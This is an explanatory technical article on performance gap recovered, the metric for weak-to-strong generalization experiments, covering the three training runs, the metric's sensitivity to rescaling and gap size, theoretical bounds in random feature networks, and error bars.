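# Performance gap recovered (PGR) as a metric for weak-to-strong generalization

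## How weak-to-strong experiments work and what PGR measures

In a weak-to-strong experiment, researchers train a capable AI model on answers from a less capable one, including its errors. Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how close the capable model comes to the performance it would have reached if trained on correct answers. The score is a fraction that equals 0 if the capable model does no better than the less capable one, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues introduced PGR at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), and the conference version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024.

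The experiment stands in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. Developers steer language models largely through human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated behavior more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good behavior from bad. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no rater can reliably check for safety or for whether it follows the user's intentions. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), calls humans "weak supervisors" relative to such a model.

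Replacing the human supervisor with a small model lets a laboratory run the experiment quickly, on almost any task and without human raters. The large model might copy its supervisor's mistakes, since it is trained to reproduce the supervisor's labels. But it may already have learned most of what the task requires during pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), in which case the flawed labels only need to indicate which task is meant. The large model could then answer correctly where its supervisor was wrong. Burns and colleagues call this second outcome weak-to-strong generalization, and PGR measures how much of it an experiment produced.

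### The three training runs

An experiment needs two pretrained models of different capability, a measure of performance such as accuracy, and a task with ground truth, meaning labels that the experimenters treat as correct. The 2023 study used models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Its largest group of tasks was 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. The researchers turned every dataset into yes-or-no questions. For example, a multiple-choice item became several question-answer pairs, and the model judged whether each answer was right. They balanced the two classes, so random guessing scores 50%.

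They then finetuned the models, that is, trained them further on the task, in three separate runs.

1. **Weak supervisor.** The researchers split the training data in half and keep related items, such as two questions about the same passage, on the same side. They finetune the small model on the first half with correct labels. The small model then predicts answers for the second half, and these predictions are the weak labels. On the language tasks the labels are "soft": the supervisor passes on a probability, say 0.7 for "yes", and not a bare verdict.
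2. **Strong student.** The researchers finetune the large model on the second half, with the weak labels in place of the correct ones. On the language tasks even the decision when to stop training depends on accuracy against weak labels, which the researchers check on a separate validation set.
3. **Strong ceiling.** The researchers finetune another copy of the same large model on correct labels. Burns and colleagues describe its performance, intuitively, as "everything the strong model knows".

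The split prevents the supervisor from labeling its own training examples. If it labeled them, it could reproduce memorized answers, and the student would learn from better labels than the supervisor's measured performance implies.

Implementations differ in which half of the data they use to train the ceiling. In the original script of the code repository, also titled *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the ceiling trains on the second half, so the student and ceiling train on the same examples and differ only in the labels. A later script trains all ground-truth models, including the ceiling, on the first half. According to the README, the code does not use exactly the paper's settings.

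The researchers then test all three models on the same examples, which were held out of training, and grade every answer against ground truth rather than the weak labels. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, used four portions of data: correct labels for training the supervisor, weak labels for training the student, more weak labels for deciding when to stop training, and correct labels for the test.

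The 2023 study also applied this design to chess puzzles and reward modeling. For chess, the supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles, the student trained on another 50,000 labeled with the supervisor's most likely move, and the test used 5,000 more. For reward modeling, the models predicted which of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred. The supervisor trained on half of the available comparisons and labeled the rest. The "ground truth" here is the raters' own choices, which are correct only because the experiment treats them as correct.

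### The ratio

The three tests yield three numbers, and PGR combines them:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

The numerator is the student's gain over its supervisor. The denominator is the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, or the most that better labels could have added under this setup. Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%. Then

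$$\text{PGR} = \frac{70 - 60}{80 - 60} = \frac{10}{20} = 0.5$$

The student gained 10 of a possible 20 percentage points, so it recovered half the gap. Papers write this as 0.5 or 50%. The second form can be confusing because it is a percentage of the gap, not of the test questions. With a 20-point gap, each extra point of student accuracy adds 0.05 to PGR, or 5 percentage points.

Accuracy is only one possible input. EleutherAI uses ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a theoretical analysis of linear regression, uses risk, or expected error. Lower risk is better, so both subtractions change direction:

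$$\text{PGR} = \frac{R_{\text{weak}} - R_{\text{student}}}{R_{\text{weak}} - R_{\text{ceiling}}}$$

For the models above, error rates of 40%, 30% and 20% again give 10/20, or 0.5.

A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, as would happen if it reproduced all of the supervisor's answers. In the example, it would score 60%, although the same model can reach 80% when trained on correct labels. A PGR of 1 means that the student matched the ceiling, so training on the flawed labels did not reduce its measured performance. Both ends of the scale are relative. In the example, a student with a PGR of 0 would still score 10 points better than guessing, and one with a PGR of 1 would still get one question in five wrong.

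PGR is an odd measure of training success because the basic method trains the student to match the weak labels, yet a student that matched them perfectly would score 0. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited training data, simply fitting the weak labels should lead to perfect imitation. In practice, they trained on limited data for a few passes at most, and their students copied much, but not all, of what the supervisor did. Students often agreed with their supervisor on a noticeably larger share of test items than the supervisor got right, which can only happen if the student repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes.

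### Ground truth inside and outside the experiment

The experiment uses correct labels to train the supervisor, train the ceiling model and grade the test. Nobody would have these labels for the tasks that motivate the research. For example, if people cannot tell whether a million lines of code written by a model are safe, they have no correct labels with which to grade the student or train a ceiling model. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this and allow ground truth in the experiment "for scientific and evaluation purposes".

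Researchers can therefore use PGR on tasks with known answers to find a training method that scores well, then apply that method to tasks where they can't compute PGR. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post on using the approach alongside tools that help humans evaluate AI, calls this last step a "leap of faith on generalization", though it adds that extremely expensive evaluation might still allow checks in rare cases. EleutherAI similarly concludes from its own experiments that someone has to verify that a model generalized as intended, which takes a signal more reliable than naive human supervision.

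It also follows that a training method must not use the ground truth it is scored against. In the 2023 study, students often improved at first and then got worse as they picked up the supervisor's errors. Using the correct test labels just to choose the best stopping point raised PGR on the language tasks by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by 10 compared with a stopping rule that used only weak labels. On reward modeling, the improvement was around 5 points. Burns and colleagues call this use of test labels "cheating" and do not count it as a valid method.

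Researchers can also use the correct labels indirectly, which is harder to avoid. If they try many methods and keep the one with the highest PGR, they have used the labels to choose. The OpenAI team reports checking results against ground truth many times during development. As a safeguard, it held back GPT-4 (its largest model) and about half of the language tasks until it had settled on its methods.

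The stand-in could also be too easy. Burns and colleagues name two reasons for thinking so:

- Future models may be very good at predicting what humans will say, and so at copying human errors, whereas the large models in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting small models.
- Pretraining text already contains human-level answers to many of the test tasks, so the ability in question may be unusually simple to bring out.

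The team tested the second worry with images, using an older image classifier, AlexNet, to supervise DINO models, which had learned from images without labels. AlexNet scored 56.6%. With the smaller DINO model, the student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of about 58%. With the larger one, the student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of about 42%. The larger student is more accurate but has a lower PGR because the gap between AlexNet and its ceiling is more than twice as wide. The effect evidently does not require the model to have seen the answers in pretraining, though the first worry remains unresolved.

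### The 2023 results

The PGR values that made the metric known are medians across the 22 datasets in the language tasks. With simple finetuning on weak labels, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak and the student had many orders of magnitude more compute. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and was often above 50% for the largest students.

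The most cited improvement came from an added confidence term. Simple finetuning penalizes the student for every departure from the weak labels. The modified loss splits the penalty in two:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f(x), f_w(x)) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f(x), \hat{f}_t(x))$$

Here CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, $f(x)$ is the student's prediction, $f_w(x)$ is the weak label, and $\hat{f}_t(x)$ is the student's own prediction rounded to yes or no. The second term reinforces the answer the student already favors, even where the supervisor disagrees. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises early in training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-4 trained this way with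 a GPT-2-level supervisor performs somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on these tasks.

The gain depended on scale, and for smaller students the confidence term did slightly worse than simple finetuning. EleutherAI used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where the models had not already reached near-perfect scores. The confidence term beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is consistent with OpenAI's 2023 curves, which also show little effect at roughly that size.

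Results outside the language tasks were weaker. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, though, it fell as the student grew. On reward modeling, simple finetuning usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and PGR almost never exceeded 20%, even when the two models were fairly close in compute. The reward modeling result is the most discouraging for the original purpose because reward modeling, unlike the language benchmarks, is part of RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF in its simple form may scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

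Researchers have continued to use PGR. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) restates the three runs and the ratio unchanged. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues made PGR the score that a team of AI agents had to maximize.

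## What the formula keeps and what it discards

PGR depends only on where the student lies between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling. This makes scores comparable across tasks with different units and difficulties, which is the reason for normalizing. It also means two experiments with the same PGR can differ greatly in how much the student gained, and a better student can have a lower PGR.

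### Rescaling performance

Suppose researchers replace every performance value $m$ with $am + b$, where $a$ is any number except zero. The constant $b$ cancels in the subtractions and the factor $a$ cancels in the division:

$$\frac{(a \cdot \text{student} + b) - (a \cdot \text{weak} + b)}{(a \cdot \text{ceiling} + b) - (a \cdot \text{weak} + b)} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

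Error rate is 1 minus accuracy, so $a = -1$ and $b = 1$, and accuracy and error rate always give the same PGR. Correcting for guessing doesn't change PGR either. On a balanced yes-or-no task, one could rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. Accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% then become 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and PGR is still 0.5.

A nonlinear rescaling stretches some parts of the scale more than others, and this does change PGR. A common example is log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers. Take a supervisor at 60%, a student at 80% and a ceiling at 95%:

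$$\text{accuracy: } \frac{80 - 60}{95 - 60} = 0.57 \qquad \text{log-odds: } \frac{1.39 - 0.41}{2.94 - 0.41} = 0.39$$

On the accuracy scale, the student has covered 20 of the 35 points between 60% and 95%. But going from 80% to 95% cuts errors from one in five to one in twenty, and log-odds give this gain more weight than the gain from 60% to 80%. Neither scale is the correct one. Accuracy counts every additional right answer equally, while log-odds treat improvements near a perfect score as harder to get.

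The choice doesn't matter for ranking students that share a supervisor and a ceiling. PGR then rises whenever student performance rises, and any rescaling that preserves the order of performances also preserves the order of PGRs. So a study that compares training methods on one task, with the same two models, would rank the methods identically on accuracy and on log-odds. Comparisons between tasks have no such protection, as two invented tasks show:

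| Task | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR on accuracy | PGR on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80% | 95% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| B | 50% | 65% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The student recovers more of the gap on task A than on task B when performance is measured by accuracy, but the order reverses with log-odds. A median over many tasks, such as the one Burns and colleagues report for their 22 language datasets, therefore depends partly on the choice of accuracy.

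EleutherAI's replication measures performance with ROC AUC, which is further removed from accuracy than log-odds are because a model's accuracy does not determine its AUC. AUC depends only on how a classifier ranks positive examples against negative ones. If a student assigns every positive example a probability of 0.9 and every negative example 0.6, it answers "yes" every time at the usual cutoff of 0.5 and gets 50% accuracy on a balanced test. Its AUC is a perfect 1, so it would have recovered the whole gap on that measure despite recovering none of it on accuracy.

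Cross-entropy loss also depends on a model's confidence. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a student can be right more often than its supervisor and still have a higher loss. Two versions of the same error measure can also give different PGRs. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured mean squared error in an experiment where models estimated people's ages from photographs. If the root-mean-square errors in such a task were 10 years for the supervisor, 8 for the student and 6 for the ceiling, PGR would be 0.5. Using the mean squared errors of 100, 64 and 36 instead would give a PGR of 0.56.

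A PGR based on accuracy is therefore not directly comparable to one based on AUC or loss, even for the same datasets and models. Readers also cannot convert a PGR between accuracy and log-odds without all three underlying values.

### The size of the gain

A student that gains 1 point out of a possible 2 has the same PGR, 0.5, as one that gains 20 out of a possible 40. The earlier image experiment shows how much the size of the gap can matter. In that experiment, AlexNet (56.6% accurate) supervised two DINO models on ImageNet. The students were linear probes, simple classifiers on top of a model whose weights stay fixed. Burns and colleagues trained the probes on 40,000 images and tested them on another 10,000.

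| | DINO ResNet-50 | DINO ViT-B/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Student accuracy | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| Ceiling accuracy | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| Gain over the supervisor | 4.1 points | 7.6 points |
| Gap | 7.1 points | 18.3 points |
| PGR | 57.8% | 41.5% |

The ViT student classified about 760 more test images correctly than AlexNet did, and the ResNet-50 student about 410 more, but the ViT student's PGR of 41.5% is 16 percentage points lower. The ViT student was also half a percentage point more accurate than the ResNet-50 ceiling of 63.7%, the accuracy at which a ResNet-50 student would have a PGR of 100%.

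The ViT model is the better choice for someone who has only AlexNet's labels and needs the best possible classifier. PGR instead measures how much of a model's potential the weak labels brought out, and here the ResNet-50 model did better. Its student fell 3.0 points short of its ceiling, while the ViT student fell 10.7 points short. This measure is closer to the worry behind weak-to-strong research, which is that very capable models will perform far below their ability under human supervision. The normalization is reasonable for that purpose, but a PGR reported without the accuracies doesn't show which model is more accurate.

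The same arithmetic affects trends with model size. On chess puzzles, PGR fell as the student grew. Burns and colleagues also describe these students' accuracy curves as flattening when the gap between the two models widens. If a larger student has a higher ceiling but is no more accurate than a smaller one after training on weak labels, the numerator stays the same while the denominator grows, so PGR falls. The decline is therefore not evidence that larger students do worse on the puzzles, but it still matters because it means that weak labels bring out a shrinking share of what larger models could do.

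### Changing the weak supervisor

The supervisor's performance appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so a better supervisor moves the zero point of the scale and shortens the distance to 1. Take the earlier example, where a supervisor at 60%, a student at 70% and a ceiling at 80% gave a PGR of 0.5. Researchers then replace the supervisor with one that scores 74%, and the new student reaches 76%:

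$$\frac{76 - 74}{80 - 74} = 0.33$$

The new student is 6 points more accurate, and its PGR is a third lower. To see how good it would have to be to keep the same PGR, solve the formula for student performance:

$$\text{student} = (1 - \text{PGR}) \cdot \text{weak} + \text{PGR} \cdot \text{ceiling}$$

At a PGR of 0.5 and a fixed ceiling, the student must gain half a point for every point the supervisor gains to keep PGR constant. The supervisor improved by 14 points, so the student needed to gain 7 to reach 77%, but it gained 6. The gap between the supervisor and the ceiling was then only 6 points, so each point of student accuracy changed PGR by about 0.17, and the one-point shortfall lowered it from 0.50 to 0.33.

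Something similar happened in an experiment by Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*. They trained Llama2-70b, a model with 70 billion parameters, on solutions to grade-school math problems (the GSM8K dataset) from three smaller models. Each small model first trained on 7,000 problems with correct solutions, and the test had 1,319 problems. Their method doesn't use all of the weak solutions. It keeps a problem only if the small model and the large one, which sees a few worked examples in its prompt, arrive at the same final answer. The best students from this stage scored as follows:

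| Weak supervisor | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Gain in points | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 25.17% | 60.12% | 34.95 | 75.7% |
| Llama2-7b | 33.81% | 63.76% | 29.95 | 78.5% |
| Mistral-7b | 59.51% | 68.39% | 8.88 | 71.4% |

Mistral-7b produced the most accurate student, Gemma-2b the largest gain and Llama2-7b the highest PGR. Someone asking which small model makes the best supervisor would get a different answer from each column. (The printed PGR for Gemma-2b appears to be a point too high. The other scores imply a ceiling of about 72%, which would put it at 74.7%, but the order stays the same.)

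The three measures also rank the weak models differently when the student is simply finetuned on all of the weak solutions. Students scored 29.04% with Gemma-2b, 42.38% with Llama2-7b and 61.33% with Mistral-7b, for PGRs of 8.3%, 22.5% and 14.6%. Mistral-7b's student gained less than 2 points and Gemma-2b's gained almost 4, yet the PGR is higher with Mistral-7b. The gap was only about 12 points for Mistral-7b, against about 47 for Gemma-2b, so each point gained raised PGR almost four times as much.

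Yang and colleagues put the PGR values in an appendix and remark that the differences between weak models "do not provide meaningful insights". The main text uses test accuracy instead, which they consider a more detailed picture of performance. They don't explain the remark further, but a likely reason is that the floor varies. The supervisors' accuracies range from 25% to 60%, so a PGR of zero means a different accuracy for each one. PGR does support the paper's comparison between its new method and plain finetuning, because the two methods have the same floor and ceiling when the supervisor is the same. The new method has a far higher PGR with each of the three supervisors.

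A comparison across supervisors can still mean something if one reads it correctly. PGR also equals 1 minus the student's remaining shortfall as a share of the gap:

$$\text{PGR} = 1 - \frac{\text{ceiling} - \text{student}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

When the ceiling is fixed, a better supervisor raises PGR only if the student's shortfall from the ceiling shrinks by a larger proportion than the supervisor's. The rise in PGR that Burns and colleagues observed with larger supervisors on the language tasks is therefore a stronger result than an increase in student accuracy alone. A fall in PGR is harder to interpret, because the student may have improved or become worse.

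### PGR in terms of excess risk

Theoretical work mostly studies regression, where a model predicts a number and its error is the squared distance from the right one. If the test labels contain random noise, even a perfect model has some error. Excess risk is the error beyond this unavoidable part:

$$\text{ER}(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[(f(x) - f_*(x))^2\right]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's prediction for input $x$, $f_*(x)$ is the true value without noise, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average, which Dong and colleagues take over test inputs and over random draws of the training data. As with any error measure, both subtractions in PGR change direction:

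$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{ER}_{\text{weak}} - \text{ER}_{\text{student}}}{\text{ER}_{\text{weak}} - \text{ER}_{\text{ceiling}}}$$

PGR is the same for total risk as for excess risk, because the unavoidable noise adds the same constant to all three errors and that constant cancels when they are subtracted. Excess risk has the advantage of being zero when the model has learned the true function exactly.

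Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) note in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* that this loss-based definition equals the original accuracy-based one. The two are exactly equal if the loss is the error rate. For squared error, which they analyze, the formula is the same but the scale differs, so their values are not directly comparable with PGRs from classification tasks.

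A better supervisor can lower PGR in this setting too. Dong and colleagues, who report PGR alongside an "outperforming ratio" that uses a different reference model, split the supervisor's error into variance, which comes from noise in its training labels, and bias, which comes from the limits of its features. In their model, the student can remove much of the variance but may inherit the bias. Suppose the supervisor has a variance of 0.10 and a bias of 0.01, the student removes 90% of the variance and none of the bias, and the ceiling has no error. The supervisor's error is then 0.11, the student's is 0.02, and PGR is 0.82. If training on more correct labels reduces the supervisor's variance to 0.01, its error falls to 0.02, the student's falls to 0.011, and PGR falls to 0.45. PGR falls even though both models improve, because variance now makes up a smaller share of the supervisor's error.

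Their theorem gives a lower bound on PGR. If the bias is small but not negligible, this bound is highest when the supervisor has the fewest labels the theorem allows. In simulations with 40 runs per setting, measured PGR could also decline as the supervisor got more labels, but it generally rose as the student got more weak labels.

### When PGR approaches 1

If the ceiling's excess risk is zero, the formula simplifies to

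$$\text{PGR} = 1 - \frac{\text{ER}_{\text{student}}}{\text{ER}_{\text{weak}}}$$

Near the top of the scale, PGR differs little between students whose errors differ by orders of magnitude. A student with a tenth of its supervisor's error has a PGR of 0.9, one with a hundredth has 0.99, and one with a thousandth has 0.999. The last student has a hundredth of the first's error, but their PGRs differ by less than 0.1.

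Medvedev and colleagues encountered this in a simple model where they could prove how well the student does. Both supervisor and student are random feature networks, which have a first layer of fixed random weights and a second layer that is trained. A network's strength is the number of units in its first layer. The supervisor trains on correct labels until it reaches the lowest error possible with its units, so only its size limits it. The much larger student starts from zero and trains on the supervisor's outputs.

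The student must stop training early to outperform the supervisor, because it learns the simple components of the supervisor's function before the intricate ones. If the true function consists of simple components, the supervisor's intricate components are error, and a student that stops early enough avoids learning most of that error. A student that trains to the end copies the supervisor exactly, so its PGR is 0.

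For networks with the ReLU activation (which replaces negative values with zero) and a suitable class of true functions, the ratio of student error to supervisor error provably goes to zero as the supervisor grows. PGR therefore comes arbitrarily close to 1. This result does not require knowing the ceiling's error. That error cannot be negative, so 1 minus the error ratio is a lower bound on PGR whenever the student beats its supervisor.

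A PGR near 1 sounds like the strongest possible result, but the paper calls PGR "not a fine enough measure" of weak-to-strong generalization. The limit shows only that the student's error shrinks faster than the supervisor's, without indicating how much faster. The paper therefore also expresses student error as a power of supervisor error. Under a further assumption about the statistics of the features, the power for ReLU networks is at least 1.49, and it is 2 for a particular type of linear network. Ignoring constant factors and taking the ceiling's error as zero, powers of 1.5 and 2 would give these values:

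| Supervisor error | Student error, power 1.5 | PGR | Student error, power 2 | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.00000001 | 0.9999 |

In the bottom row the two students' errors differ by a factor of 100, and both PGRs round to 0.99 or more.

The paper also proves a limit on how far the student can improve. Scale the true function so that a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1. Then, however long the student trains,

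$$\text{ER}_{\text{student}} \geq \frac{3}{4}\,\text{ER}_{\text{weak}}^2$$

The student's error can thus be at most quadratically smaller than the supervisor's. A supervisor that has learned almost nothing cannot produce a good student, and the student's error can approach zero only if the supervisor's does too. Using a chain of students doesn't remove the limit, although it lowers the constant in the bound from 3/4 to 1/4.

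This limit also caps PGR. With a ceiling error of zero, the exact form of the bound implies that PGR cannot exceed about 0.28 if the supervisor's error is 0.9, 0.62 if it is 0.5, and 0.91 if it is 0.1. PGR alone therefore does not show how close a student came to the best achievable result. A PGR of 0.6 would be nearly the best possible with a supervisor error of 0.5, but mediocre with an error of 0.1.

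Oliveira and Paquette (2026) later examined how tight the limit is in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*. They found that ReLU networks reach quadratic improvement when the true function has a single level of complexity. This result also depends on an assumption about the statistics of the features. If the function mixes several levels, the improvement can fall short of quadratic because the student would need to stop training at different times for different components.

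The limit applies to random feature networks whose supervisor is as good as its units allow, and Medvedev and colleagues leave open whether more complex models have a similar limit. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead studies supervisors trained on a limited number of noisy labels. If such a supervisor fits the noise too closely, its error may not shrink at all with more data, yet a well-tuned student can still improve at the best rate any method could achieve. PGR would then approach 1 even though the supervisor never improves. If the supervisor's size and settings are already optimal for its data, the student's error cannot fall at a faster rate than the supervisor's. In random feature ridge regression, a high PGR may therefore reflect a badly tuned supervisor as much as a good student.

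## Statistical error when the gap is small

PGR divides by the gap, so a narrow gap magnifies any error in the three accuracies. In the earlier image experiment, a 1-point error in the student's accuracy changes PGR by 14 percentage points for ResNet-50, whose gap is 7.1 points, and by 5.5 percentage points for ViT, whose gap is 18.3 points. When the gap is only a point or two, ordinary noise can push PGR far below 0 or far above 1, and the usual method for calculating error bars fails.

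### Sources of error

One source of error is the finite test set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. A model's accuracy on the sample differs by chance from its accuracy on the population. If the model answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the typical size of this deviation, or standard error, is

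$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 70% accuracy, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 questions and 0.5 with 10,000. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side.

Training is also partly random. For instance, the order of the examples depends on a random seed, and the same model trained with another seed gives somewhat different answers. A different data split also changes the supervisor's mistakes, and therefore the labels the student learns from.

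Researchers often report only the spread across seeds. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that this misses the error from the choice of test questions, since every run uses the same ones. In Wang's example, model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. Each model might give the same answers on every run, so repeating the test would show no variation. But the number of correct answers would typically vary by about 5 between samples of 100 questions, so a difference of 2 is weak evidence that B is better.

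An error bar calculated from the test items of a single run doesn't show how much the result would change with retraining. To include variation from the data split and the training seeds, the whole experiment has to be repeated several times, each with a new split and new seeds for all three models. The error bar also has to account for the limited number of test items.

### From errors in accuracy to errors in PGR

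Suppose one of the three accuracies rises by a small amount $\varepsilon$ while the other two stay the same. Differentiating the formula for PGR gives the effect of each change:

- If the student's accuracy rises, PGR rises by $\varepsilon / \text{gap}$.
- If the ceiling rises, PGR falls by $\text{PGR} \cdot \varepsilon / \text{gap}$.
- If the supervisor's accuracy rises, PGR falls by $(1-\text{PGR}) \cdot \varepsilon / \text{gap}$.

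Variance is the square of the standard error. When errors are independent, their variances add up after multiplication by the squares of these factors:

$$\text{Var}(\text{PGR}) \approx \frac{\text{Var}(\text{student}) + \text{PGR}^2\,\text{Var}(\text{ceiling}) + (1-\text{PGR})^2\,\text{Var}(\text{weak})}{\text{gap}^2}$$

Errors in the student's accuracy always count in full. Errors in the ceiling hardly matter when PGR is near 0, because the student's gain is then close to zero and a small change in the gap barely affects the ratio. Errors in the supervisor's accuracy hardly matter when PGR is near 1, because they change the gain and the gap by the same amount when the two are almost equal. At a PGR of 0.5, the supervisor's and the ceiling's variances each get a quarter of the weight of the student's. Because the variance of PGR is divided by the squared gap, halving the gap doubles the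 standard error.

Applied to the image experiment, with its 10,000 test images, the formula gives these values:

| | DINO ResNet-50 | DINO ViT-B/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of supervisor | 0.50 points | 0.50 points |
| Standard error of student | 0.49 points | 0.48 points |
| Standard error of ceiling | 0.48 points | 0.43 points |
| Gap | 7.1 points | 18.3 points |
| PGR | 57.8% | 41.5% |
| Standard error of PGR | 8.4 percentage points | 3.2 percentage points |
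| 95% interval for PGR | 41% to 74% | 35% to 48% |

The accuracies are about equally precise in both columns, so nearly all of the difference in the last two rows comes from the gap. The two PGRs differ by 16 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9 if the errors are independent, so the ViT student's lower PGR could be due to chance. Its higher accuracy is very unlikely to be, because its 3.5-point lead over the ResNet-50 student is about five standard errors. These standard errors include only uncertainty from the test set, not variation between training runs.

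### Models tested on the same items

The errors are unlikely to be independent, because all three models answer the same test items. If the test happens to contain many hard images, all three accuracies fall together and PGR may barely change. The full formula includes the covariances, which measure how far two errors move together. It adds three terms to the numerator of the variance formula:

$$-\,2\,\text{PGR}\,\text{Cov}(\text{student}, \text{ceiling}) \;-\; 2(1-\text{PGR})\,\text{Cov}(\text{student}, \text{weak}) \;+\; 2\,\text{PGR}(1-\text{PGR})\,\text{Cov}(\text{ceiling}, \text{weak})$$

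When PGR is between 0 and 1, its variance shrinks if the student's errors are positively correlated with those of the supervisor or the ceiling. The variance grows if the supervisor's and the ceiling's errors are positively correlated with each other but not with the student's, because both then push PGR in the same direction.

If the three accuracies have equal variances and every pair of models has the same correlation $\rho$, the standard error is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times its value at zero correlation. The actual correlations can't be determined from the published accuracies, but 0.5 is a reasonable guess. Wang compared a very large number of pairs of language models and found that the variance of the difference between two models is usually about equal to the variance of one model's score, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. With that correlation, the standard errors in the image experiment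 would be about 6 and 2.3 percentage points instead of 8.4 and 3.2.

Researchers who have the individual answers don't need to guess. Let $s_i$, $c_i$ and $w_i$ be 1 if the student, ceiling and supervisor answer item $i$ correctly and 0 if they don't. For each item, calculate

$$d_i = s_i - \text{PGR} \cdot c_i - (1-\text{PGR}) \cdot w_i$$

The standard error of PGR is then approximately the standard deviation of $d_i$ divided by $\sqrt{n} \cdot \text{gap}$. This accounts for all the covariances. Items that all three models get right or all three get wrong have $d_i = 0$, so only items on which the models differ add to the error.

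A joint bootstrap does the same by simulation. It draws $n$ items at random from a test set of $n$ items, with repeats allowed, and keeps the three models' answers to each item together. It then recalculates the three accuracies and PGR from this sample, and repeats this several thousand times. The spread of the resulting PGRs estimates the error due to the test set. Drawing a separate sample for each model would remove the correlations between the models' answers and usually make the error look too large.

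The bootstrap should also keep related items together. If several yes-or-no items come from one multiple-choice question, as in the 2023 study, it should draw whole questions rather than single items, because a model that misunderstands a question may get all of its items wrong. Miller reports that accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but increased it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

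Comparing two training methods on one task is easier than estimating either PGR. If both students share a supervisor and a ceiling, then

$$\text{PGR}_1 - \text{PGR}_2 = \frac{\text{student}_1 - \text{student}_2}{\text{gap}}$$

As long as the true gap is positive, researchers can tell which of two methods is better by comparing their students' accuracy on the same questions. Error in the supervisor's or ceiling's measured accuracy doesn't affect this comparison, so a small gap only makes it hard to estimate how much better a method is in units of PGR.

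When a study compares many methods, some differences will also look significant by chance. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs at the usual 5% level produced at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations, and correcting for the number of tests reduced this to about 4%. With six real language models and 1,497 questions, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 afterwards.

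### A gap of two points

The variance formula is an approximation that works only if the errors are small compared with the gap. The following table applies it to a student with 70% accuracy and a PGR of 0.5, assuming independent errors:

| Gap | Standard error of PGR with 1,000 items | Items needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.09 | about 800 |
| 10 points | 0.18 | about 3,100 |
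| 5 points | 0.35 | about 12,600 |
| 2 points | 0.89 | about 79,000 |

With 1,000 items, the 95% interval in the last row is wrong as well as wide. The supervisor scores 69%, the student 70% and the ceiling 71%, so PGR is 0.5, and the formula gives an interval from −1.2 to 2.2. The formula fails here because the gap's standard error is 2 points, as large as the gap itself. Suppose the student's measured gain stays at 1 point. If the measured gap is one standard error higher, at 4 points, PGR is 0.25. If it is one standard error lower, at 0, PGR is undefined. A gap of half a point gives a PGR of 2, and a gap of minus half a point gives −2.

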